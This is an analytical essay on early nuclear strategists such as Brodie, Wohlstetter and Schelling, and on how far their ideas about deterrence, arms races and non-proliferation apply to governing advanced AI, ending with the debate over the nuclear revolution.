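# Nuclear-age strategic analogies for advanced AI and how far they hold

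## What the first nuclear strategists argued, 1945 to 1966

Nuclear-age strategic analogies for advanced AI apply ideas about nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence. Most of those ideas date from the twenty years after August 1945, when American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. During those years, a small group of civilian writers tried to work out how such a weapon would change war. Researchers and officials now use their conclusions to predict how AI will change the balance of power among states, and to advise governments on it.

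The predictions mostly concern AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Their abilities remain uneven, so it is debatable whether they amount to AGI. No publicly known system is a superintelligence.

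Much of the comparison between AI and the bomb rests on the possibility that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Sceptics instead class AI with electricity, as a general-purpose technology that people use across the economy and whose effects depend on wide adoption. Judging between these views requires knowing what the nuclear strategists claimed, including the conditions that people who quote them tend to leave out.

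### Brodie: a force for averting war

When news of Hiroshima arrived, Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old Yale professor who wrote about naval power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he dropped that subject within days and began a book about the new weapon. He edited the book, *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), and wrote two of its chapters; four Yale colleagues wrote the rest. Brodie started from eight propositions about the bomb as a piece of military equipment rather than from its horror. He thought the horror made it essential for governments to decide correctly but didn't help them identify the correct decisions.

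Brodie concluded that one to ten atomic bombs would finish any city in the world, including New York, as a working part of its country's economy. The Hiroshima bomb had flattened about four square miles, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, thought the Nagasaki bomb could have destroyed ten. Some American air force officers were telling the press that two days of ordinary bombing could have done as much damage to Hiroshima as the atomic bomb did. Brodie agreed, but added that the 500 or more bombers needed for this could destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same time if they carried atomic bombs.

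He saw no prospect of an adequate defence against atomic bombs. On 28 August 1944, the best day of the British defence against the German V-1 flying bomb, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. London could absorb the four that reached it, but it could not have absorbed four atomic bombs. Defences had always worked by reducing an attack to a level the target could withstand. A city could withstand so little atomic attack that only a perfect defence would protect it.

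The atomic bomb also extended the range of existing bombers. A bomber carrying ordinary explosives must return and fly many missions to justify its cost, but a single atomic attack can justify losing the plane on a one-way flight. In November 1945 an American B-29 flew almost 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington. Brodie took that distance as a rough measure of the new range and inferred that every great power could already strike the cities of every other from its own territory.

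It followed that neither a larger air force nor a larger stock of bombs would make a country safe. Suppose that 500 bombs on target would practically eliminate a country's industry. An attacker with 5,000 could lose nine out of ten on the way and still do that damage. If 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, a country with 6,000 has little advantage over a rival with 2,000. A superior army protects its country because it can beat the inferior one in the field, but bombs sent against an enemy's cities do not stop the enemy's bombs.

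In his remaining propositions, Brodie argued that uranium was plentiful relative to the bomb's power, about a thousand times as common in the earth's crust as gold, and that other states would be producing bombs in quantity within five to ten years, whatever the United States did about its secrets. He was less worried about sabotage. The chemist Harold Urey had reportedly warned that an enemy could check twenty bombs into the baggage rooms of twenty railway stations. Brodie answered that the mechanism was heavy and intricate, that the police would probably find the fourth or fifth bomb if they missed the first three, and that one discovery would expose the whole plan.

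Many people concluded from a list like this that the bomb favours whoever strikes first. Oppenheimer called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie (1946), in the book's second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this is true only on the unstated assumption that the attacker need not fear retaliation. If the victim can still hit back, the attacker loses its own cities a few hours or days after the victim does, and even a guaranteed victory is not worth that. A good chance of retaliation, or merely the attacker's belief in one, is enough to deter an attack.

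This is an argument about deterrence, which means preventing an act by making those considering it expect to lose more than they would gain, either because they would be punished or because defences would make the act fail. Brodie had argued that defences would not work, so deterrence had to rely on the threat of punishment. He wrote that the American military establishment had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

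People quote that sentence far more often than the programme that came with it. Brodie wanted a retaliatory force kept separate from the rest of the country and spread over many large reservations, with its bombs and their carriers underground where possible. It would have its own communications and a commander with the authority to act once he knew for certain that atomic bombs were falling, even if the government had been destroyed. Brodie also saw some value in arming ships, since an enemy cannot know a fleet's position in advance. He dismissed proposals to disperse the cities themselves, which some planners estimated would cost 300 billion dollars. Stretching a city three miles square into a strip nine miles long and one mile wide would only mean that the enemy needed three bombs instead of one.

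Another option was to strike while rivals still had no bombs. This would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Brodie remarked that the American constitution apparently forbade striking first to remove a threat, and he expected the American nuclear monopoly to be short anyway.

Brodie also did not think the bomb had abolished war. A ruler like Hitler might use the widespread fear of it for blackmail, making one bloodless gain after another until war came anyway. Brodie still planned for troops to invade and repel invasions after the cities had been destroyed. He dismissed the worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it, because he thought the attacker would be obvious when there were only two or three major powers.

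Brodie's argument was weakest on whether the retaliatory force would survive. He thought it unlikely that any attacker could count on destroying all of it in one blow, but his evidence was thin. He cited the German launching sites for V-1s and V-2 rockets, which the Allies had hit with thousands of tons of bombs but put out of use only by occupying them. He conceded that atomic bombs might make an essential difference against such sites.

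### Two dissents: Borden and Blackett

William Borden, a lawyer who later ran the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, expected the enemy to target that force. His book *There Will Be No Time* appeared in the same year as Brodie's. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), it argued that cities and industries were obsolete as instruments of war and that victory would depend on eliminating the opponent's forces and stockpiles. Borden therefore called for a navy that could disperse the weapons, a large espionage service to offset the value of surprise, and joint Arctic defences with Canada. He believed that if the disorder of 1946 continued, a dictatorship would start an atomic war aimed at America.

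Borden's theory points to what strategists call a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot retaliate effectively. He and Brodie disagreed about which targets justified using a bomb. Brodie expected bombs to stay too scarce for fifteen or twenty years to use on scattered targets ("One does not shoot rabbits with elephant guns"). The war Borden described requires plentiful bombs, knowledge of where the enemy keeps his, and carriers accurate enough to hit them. None of this existed in 1946, but all of it was technically possible, and Brodie's theory offered no response to it except better hiding places.

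The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who had analysed military operations during the war, thought that both men overrated the weapon. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948) he compared the atomic bomb with ordinary bombing. Allied aircraft had dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, and armies had still been needed to defeat it. He reasoned that a modest stock of atomic bombs could do damage on a similar scale, and so would not by itself decide a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union.

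Brodie had anticipated part of this. He granted that high explosive and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but argued that an atomic attack could inflict in a day or a week what Germany suffered over years, leaving no chance to repair the damage or mobilise the survivors. That is a good reply if the attacker has hundreds of bombs, but Blackett's sums were reasonable for the small stocks of 1948. They no longer held after the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, which both superpowers had tested by the mid-1950s and which can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

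### Wohlstetter: possession does not deter

By then many commentators thought the matter had settled itself. Time's *The Pistol and the Claw* described a gunfight in which whoever shoots first also dies, because the man he shoots fires back by reflex. Later writers called this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deliberately echoes that phrase. It refers to a proposed condition in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it.

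Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force, and had spent much of the decade studying how bombers might survive an attack on their airfields. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), which the journal *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959, listed eminent believers in an automatic balance, from Winston Churchill to George Kennan. The list included Blackett, who had doubted the bomb in 1948 but by 1956 was asking how little effort the West would need to keep global war abolished.

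Wohlstetter's favourite example came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere had tacitly assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that would fail only if a hit left them inside the crater, the chance of one surviving such a large attack would be on the order of one in a million.

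What deters, then, is the part of a force that an attack would leave in working order. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Wohlstetter broke the task into six hurdles and insisted that a weapon had to clear every one:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate, over communications that the enemy has tried to wreck;
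4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get through the enemy's fighters and missiles;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

No weapon then in service or being designed did well at all six hurdles. Missile submarines would be hard to find, but their orders might never reach them. Bombers in the air could not be destroyed at their bases, but the average American bomber flew only 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and often without bombs. Spreading bombers over more airfields was expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing sixteen million might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one. Shelters could make the last hurdle much harder. Five half-megaton weapons might destroy half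 the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but it would take about sixty if the city had good blast shelters.

A small nuclear force that can survive an attack may deter better than a much larger one that cannot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a country keeps 200 bombers on four airfields. Its enemy fires five missiles at each field, and each missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the field. The chance that a given field escapes all five is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the four escapes is about 1 per cent. Twenty missiles would almost certainly destroy all 200 bombers, which gives the enemy a reason to strike first. Now suppose that another country has only 20 missiles and hides them at sea, one to a submarine. Even if the enemy sinks half the submarines and half of the remaining missiles fail or miss, the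 country can still destroy five cities in return.

Wohlstetter treated deterrence as a comparison of risks, in which a state might attack because holding back seemed more dangerous. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Its leaders might one day face defeat in a war on their borders, revolt in Eastern Europe, or signs that the Americans were about to strike. If they also believed that surprise would keep their losses well below those of the last war, striking first would look like the smaller risk. A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes its rival is about to strike. Vulnerable forces on both sides make such an attack more tempting, since each side stands to lose its weapons by waiting. Strategic stability is the opposite condition, in which no side gains by striking first, in a crisis or before one.

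On this reasoning, some additions to an arsenal are worth very little. The United States responded to the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 by arranging to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. Wohlstetter objected that these missiles would look impressive but might not survive long enough to retaliate. He argued that the Soviet Union could hit bases so close to it with perhaps 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver across an ocean, and that the missiles would be slower to launch than bombers on alert because their liquid oxygen could not be stored for long.

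Wohlstetter's numbers were less reliable than his logic. He admitted that the performance of future weapons was wildly uncertain (the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 to some $2 million in eight years), but denied that this uncertainty would restrain an attacker, who picks the moment and knows his own forces. That seems too quick, because an attacker must still trust hundreds of missiles, never fired together before, to work within minutes of one another. Brodie had already argued that even a small chance of retaliation would weigh heavily on an attacker if the retaliation would be horrible enough. By 1961 American satellite photographs had also revealed far fewer Soviet intercontinental missiles than the alarming forecasts of the late 1950s had allowed for. These points don't save Rovere's claim about ten bombers, but they do suggest that the balance was less delicate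 in those years than Wohlstetter feared.

### Schelling: hurting without winning first

Brodie and Wohlstetter both wrote about threats of punishment, but neither had much to say about how punishing an enemy differs from defeating one. The economist Thomas Schelling made that difference his subject. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Brute force does the first, and succeeds to the extent that it overcomes the enemy's strength. The power to hurt takes nothing directly but influences the victim's choices. It works best while the violence is still in reserve, and it requires the victim to believe that giving in will spare him. This report uses "coercion" to mean using threats to make another state act, or stop acting, against its wishes; Schelling's own use of the word also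 included deterrence.

For most of history, Schelling argued, an army had to win before its country could make full use of this power, because enemy troops stood in front of the people they protected. In the First World War, the Germans could not reach most French civilians without first breaking the Allied lines. In the Second, Hitler's V-2 rockets flew over the lines to hurt Britain directly, but they carried too little explosive to decide the war. With nuclear warheads, a state can devastate an enemy's population while the enemy's army is still intact, and the enemy can do the same in return, even if it is losing. Victory, which once protected the victor's people, is now, he wrote, "no assurance against being terribly hurt."

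He argued that the United States could have exterminated the defenceless Japanese of 1945 without atomic bombs, given time and persistence. Against people who cannot resist, he wrote, an ice pick will do. Nuclear weapons changed how fast the killing could happen and at what point in a war it could come. When destruction takes hours, governments have no time to count their losses and negotiate, as they could even in the worst earlier wars.

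Schelling also gave a reason for Brodie's view that the gap between 6,000 bombs and 2,000 mattered little. The strengths of opposing armies offset each other, so the margin between them matters, but one country's suffering does not reduce the other's. A country that can expect to lose its cities therefore gains little from being able to destroy its enemy's cities three times over. These arguments grew into the thesis that mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack changed how great powers can use force against one another, which scholars later called the nuclear revolution.

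Carrying out a threat to retaliate may ruin the country that made it. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling argued that such a threat can still work as long as the other side believes it. Pedestrians who walk out against the light on a busy street stop cars in much this way, though they would come off far worse in a collision. A threat is harder to make believable when it is made on behalf of someone else. To persuade an enemy that it would fight at great cost for a distant ally, a government has to convey its intentions as well as its strength, and may have to acquire those intentions deliberately.

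Schelling acknowledged that all of this could fail for the reason Wohlstetter had given. Two gunfighters in a western town can each kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. Nuclear weapons are so efficient that they are ideal for starting a war if a surprise attack can destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons or delivery systems. If it can't, neither side has any reason to rush to attack.

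## How the nuclear comparison entered thinking about AI

The first people to apply the ideas of Schelling and his contemporaries to advanced AI were writing about machines that, unlike nuclear weapons, nobody had built. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the comparison to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he looked at earlier technology races for evidence of how long leads last. One was the race for the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States. As evidence of how a leader might behave, Bostrom also discussed what Americans had considered doing with their lead, from preventive war to placing atomic energy under an international body.

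Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), written for the director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ranked AI's military potential with that of nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the peace researcher Sophia Hatz writes that Allen and Chan compared how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They wanted to know how a government could keep its lead, support peaceful uses and limit the risk of catastrophe.

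The fullest early comparison came from Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, listed five parallels:

- both technologies need rare technical expertise;
- a few states lead, and some secrecy surrounds the work;
- both raise ethical and legal worries about the control of weapons;
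- both could quickly change strategy, armed forces and society;
- both could end in catastrophe.

Payne nevertheless thought AI was more radical than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons changed what leaders had to fear, but people still made the decisions, as they did in confusion and alarm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. AI might take over some of that judgement, without the fear, pride or dislike of losses that shape human choices. He also pointed out that a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a much stronger state, whereas a slightly worse algorithm might lose every battle. His case that AI is more radical depends on machines thinking quite unlike people. That was a natural assumption in 2018, when the best-known AI systems played Go and poker, but it is less safe for models trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

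### From a warning to a programme

The comparison spread well beyond specialists in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war." Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe other public figures making similar comparisons around that time. Elon Musk called AI a much higher risk than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an AI equivalent of the American regulator of nuclear power plants. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for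 AI Governance*. Bill Gates had made a milder comparison in 2019, calling both technologies "promising and dangerous."

These people used the bomb to convey how dangerous AI might be and to argue for controls, but American officials soon used it to argue for speed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." A month later the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It drew on Cold War deterrence for MAIM and on non-proliferation for its plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states. Researchers at RAND, Wohlstetter's old employer,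 drew mostly warnings from the same history in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025).

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judged that by September 2026 the nuclear comparison had prevailed over rivals including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. She thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy but sees some use in it. She likens an American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone to the similarly solitary decision the head of an AI company can make to release a model, though the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it.

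Other critics focus on the Manhattan Project slogan. That project built a government-owned bomb for a war that Congress had declared. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in science, which relies on private partners whose commercial terms remain unsettled. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) fears that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would not bring countries together to control AI, partly because competing companies are developing it, whereas a few states kept tight control of the bomb.

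Some veterans of nuclear policy recommend the comparison but also distrust it. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison urges leaders to "consult history" and recalls that even Henry Stimson, the hard-headed American secretary of war, proposed sharing control of the bomb with Moscow and London. Yet Allison thinks the differences matter more than the similarities, mainly because governments owned the bomb, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems.

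### What 43 studies used it for

Hatz reviewed the research literature to find out what the comparison was contributing. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, and followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works by the problem they addressed.

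| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | Secrets leak even from closely guarded projects |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, arms races, non-proliferation | Sharing complex safety technology with a rival takes trust, because it can expose sensitive information |
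| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors may find it easier to monitor chips than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Licensing, liability and accident reporting, mostly for nuclear power | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below a set limit |

The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. They borrow from the regulation of power stations, aircraft and medicines, so the success of their approach would be little evidence of whether AI resembles a nuclear bomb.

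Authors across the four areas gave similar reasons for the comparison. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power, and could cause global harm. The authors also agreed on many of the differences. AI is software, which makes it hard to monitor, it is advancing faster, and private companies lead its development. No event has produced agreement about its dangers the way Hiroshima did for the bomb. Other critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms.

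Hatz's main finding is that these differences matter less than critics suppose, because the comparison is useful in three ways that do not require close similarity. It provides terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing rivalry between states. It offers cautionary lessons about policies that failed or would not suit AI. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered giving the world's most powerful weapon to an international body.

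Her selection rules favour this conclusion. Someone who thinks nuclear history has little to teach about AI is unlikely to write a detailed study drawing lessons from it, and if they wrote a short essay saying so, it would not have qualified. The 43 works are good evidence of what researchers use the comparison for, but not of whether it served them well.

### When a warning needs similarity

The finding most convincingly supports considering a wider range of policies. Capable people once took equally drastic ideas seriously, which is enough to show that an idea for AI is worth discussing, but not that it would work.

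Borrowed vocabulary needs more care because the words come with assumptions. Writers who talk about deterring an act assume that rivals can detect it and tell who did it, and those who talk about a race assume that it has a finishing line. A writer who uses either word for AI may therefore be taking a side on a disputed point without arguing for it.

Hatz's claim needs the most qualification when it comes to cautionary lessons. One of her examples comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who described how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Ord expected key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and rivals to stay close behind. He concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build powerful systems.

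Ord's warning contains two claims. The first is that secrecy can fail despite great effort, and the Manhattan Project is enough to show this. The second is that AI secrets will leak at a similar rate, which depends on the two cases being much alike in how many people know the secrets, how easily spies can reach those people, and how much a thief can do with what he takes. Soviet spies brought home designs, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors before it could test a bomb. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training, has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. Ord's warning may therefore be too mild, but we would have to compare the two kinds of theft to know.

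Hatz draws another cautionary lesson from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The RAND researchers concluded that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead in AI. The technical differences between nuclear weapons and AI hardly affect this lesson, but it does depend on the rival's prospects. Stalin already had scientists working on a bomb and could refuse because he expected to catch up. A government that did not expect to catch up might accept terms that he rejected.

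Hatz also counts it as a cautionary lesson when researchers find that a nuclear policy would not suit AI, as many have concluded about copying the IAEA. This conclusion does not depend on AI being similar to nuclear technology. But it comes almost entirely from knowledge of AI, and nuclear history contributes only the proposal the researchers reject.

A single failure is reason enough to warn that something can go wrong, but predicting that it will happen again requires showing that the cause is still there.

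### How Korea misled Washington about Vietnam

Skipping that step has had serious consequences for governments. The standard study is *Analogies at War* (1992), in which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to the South. Khong argued that leaders use a historical analogy to define the situation they face, assess the stakes and find a possible response. They then use it to judge whether the response will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

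President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers relied most on the Korean War as an analogy for Vietnam. In June 1950 communist North Korea had invaded the South, the United States had intervened, and South Korea had survived. On this view, Vietnam was another case of a communist state attacking its neighbour, giving way would invite further attacks, and American troops could probably save South Vietnam. The analogy also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in force in Korea when American troops approached its border. Khong thought that this memory explained why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over harsher options, and that a general wish to contain communism could not.

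George Ball, the under secretary of state, had argued in a memorandum of October 1964 that South Vietnam was not Korea. South Korea had a stable government, soldiers willing to fight and the backing of the United Nations, and it had faced an open invasion. South Vietnam's governments kept falling to coups, and its main enemy was an insurgency that the North supplied and reinforced. Ball thought that France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Khong's explanation, which draws on psychology, is that people tend to choose analogies for their surface resemblance and then discount facts that do not fit. More than 58,000 Americans died in the war, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

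Yet the Korean precedent was partly useful. The fear of Chinese intervention was reasonable, because China still bordered the country under attack and still did not want American troops there. The expectation of success was disastrously wrong, because success in Korea had depended on facing a conventional invasion that a conventional army could drive back. Asking whether Vietnam was "like Korea" could not have distinguished the sound inference from the disastrous one, since the same analogy produced both.

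### A test for borrowed lessons

It is no more useful to ask whether AI is "like nuclear weapons." Each inference needs its own examination, and it carries over to AI only if it meets three requirements:

1. The lesson was true of the nuclear case.
2. The condition that made it true is known.
3. AI meets that condition.

The claim that rivals would soon know if one country built a superintelligence has a nuclear precedent in the first Soviet bomb, tested secretly in Kazakhstan in August 1949. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the foreign policy analyst Iskander Rehman recounts how British and American weather aircraft carrying special paper filters picked up radioactive samples in the following days and weeks. Some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result until they saw further intelligence, but President Truman announced the test in September. Britain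 and the United States found out quickly because a nuclear explosion in the open air throws out radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders and which hardly anything else could have produced.

AI does not meet this condition. Training or running a model releases nothing comparable, and Rehman doubts that even the developers would recognise the moment when they had a superintelligence. The inference from 1949 therefore fails. Rivals might still find out from spies, chip purchases or a sudden run of discoveries, but anyone who expects them to would need evidence of that kind.

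Some popular lessons for AI rest on mistaken nuclear history. One is that an AI disaster might frighten the world into controlling AI, as Hiroshima supposedly did for nuclear weapons. Hiroshima did produce bold proposals, but Washington and Moscow agreed on none of them. Their great success in limiting the spread of the bomb, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came in 1968. Hatz reports that the RAND researchers think the treaty came about because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

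Identifying the condition is usually the hardest part, because the nuclear age has happened only once and nobody can rerun the Cold War without a particular treaty or crisis to see what changes. Several authors in Hatz's review make this point about their own work. No science comparable to the physics of detecting bomb tests explains why the superpowers never fought a nuclear war.

### Objections to the comparison as a whole

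Some critics would drop the comparison entirely rather than separate its good inferences from its bad ones. Klyman and Piliero listed ten similarities and ten differences and judged the differences more significant. They argue that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, so inspectors can tell a weapons programme from a power programme. AI has no equivalent distinction, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, but an openly released model can spread without limit. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models, while governments built two.

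These are serious objections to copying nuclear non-proliferation, which depended on each of the conditions that AI lacks. They matter much less to other inferences, such as whether a state would risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. That question has little to do with whether drug discovery and poison-making use the same software. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend that the United States and China share AI safety technology, as Americans once shared the idea of electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Keeping one nuclear lesson while rejecting another is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a verdict on the comparison as a whole.

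Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack warn that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack risks reviving the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. Their article, *Today's AI Threat*, came from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and damage harvests around the world. The effects of nuclear winter would be uncertain and would spread from one system to another, and Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI's effects are already spreading this way through disinformation, political polarisation and fake media.

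This criticism goes too far when applied to the 2023 extinction statement. The signatories ranked AI with pandemics as well as nuclear war, and did not say how suddenly a disaster would come. Gradual harms today don't rule out abrupt ones later. The criticism is fairer when applied to the talk of a new Manhattan Project. A commission that urges the government to race to "acquire" advanced AI is treating it as something a country either has or lacks, like a bomb. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, as companies and armies learn to use it, a country could acquire it first and still fall behind.

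## Did nuclear weapons change the purpose of force, and would AI?

Brodie thought that armed forces would now exist chiefly to avert wars instead of winning them. If AI changed the purpose of force in the same way, governments would have to rethink what their armies are for, so his conclusion is a good place to apply the test for borrowed lessons. In steps, the fourth of which Schelling developed, the argument is:

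1. War would almost certainly do each side unbearable harm, meaning harm worse than the concessions that would have avoided the war.
2. Neither side can prevent this harm, whether by stopping the weapons on their way or by destroying them first.
3. Once each side has enough weapons, having more than the enemy makes no difference.
4. Each side can do the harm without first defeating the other's armed forces.
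5. Therefore neither side can win a war against the other, and the chief purpose of their forces is to avert one.

Brodie's conclusion covers only wars between states that can both retaliate, not the many wars nuclear powers have fought against countries without the bomb. It was also advice, which scholars later turned into a prediction of how governments would behave. Much of the dispute over the nuclear revolution is about that prediction.

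### The quarrel over the nuclear revolution

The best-known defender of the thesis was Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University. His evidence was mostly the absence of wars and crises. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis (1988) pointed out that the major powers had not fought one another since 1945, an unprecedented peace. The superpowers had also gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted their confrontation during the Middle East war of 1973. Even over Cuba in 1962, he argued, Kennedy had offered the Soviet Union inducements instead of pressing it as hard as he could.

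John Mueller, another political scientist, thought the bomb had little to do with this peace. In his view, two world wars had already taught governments that a third would ruin them. He wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor is more frightening than one from the fifth, but that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

Jervis replied that a war can be worth fighting if it leaves a country better off than submitting would have. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but it made sense for them to fight because submitting to Hitler would have been worse. After an all-out nuclear war, neither side would be better off than if it had submitted, and, as Schelling had also argued, there might be no time to negotiate before the worst was done. A conventional attacker can hope for a quick victory like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's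 in 1967, and conventional war, Mueller's fifth floor, has sometimes benefited the side that started it. This defends the premise about unbearable harm well, but it does not establish that the bomb caused the long peace, which memories of the last war and contentment with the post-war borders might also explain.

Two books published in 2020, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press and *The Revolution that Failed* by Brendan Rittenhouse Green, challenge the thesis on different grounds. Their evidence is what governments bought and planned. If mutual vulnerability made further competition pointless, the superpowers should have stopped competing, but they continued. Nina Tannenwald gives American examples in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's work. Richard Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority, Ronald Reagan tried to escape vulnerability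 through missile defence, and George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty restricting such defences.

Green studied the years 1969 to 1979 using some 20,000 pages of American archives. According to Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion of his book, he showed that Soviet missile submarines were more vulnerable than the unclassified literature had recognised. This is his most important finding because it bears on the premise that neither side could prevent the harm. By the early 1970s, analysts also expected Soviet missiles in fixed silos to become highly vulnerable within about fifteen years.

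Charles Glaser, whose work Green had criticised, replied in the same discussion that these weaknesses occurred at different times. When the submarines were most exposed, the silos were still safe, and by the end of the Cold War the Soviet Union was putting missiles on mobile launchers. Green himself found that MAD lasted throughout. The premise therefore held, but only because both governments kept spending money to maintain it.

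Whether superiority had stopped mattering is harder to settle. A review from Air University Press summarizes Lieber and Press's case as three claims: a nuclear stalemate is difficult to reach, it may not last, and conventional attacks can be hard to deter even while it lasts. Lieber and Press also think a small, vulnerable arsenal endangers its owner once a war has begun, because the enemy then has a strong reason to destroy it. Their example is the Soviet arsenal in the 1950s, which they say discouraged an American attack in peacetime but would have drawn a far more destructive one in war. Green adds that a state can benefit merely by making a rival doubt its own ability to retaliate.

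Jervis instead attributed the pursuit of superiority to "conventionalization", the habit of understanding nuclear weapons through ideas that predate them. He may have been right, but his theory is difficult to refute if he can explain every contrary action as a mistake.

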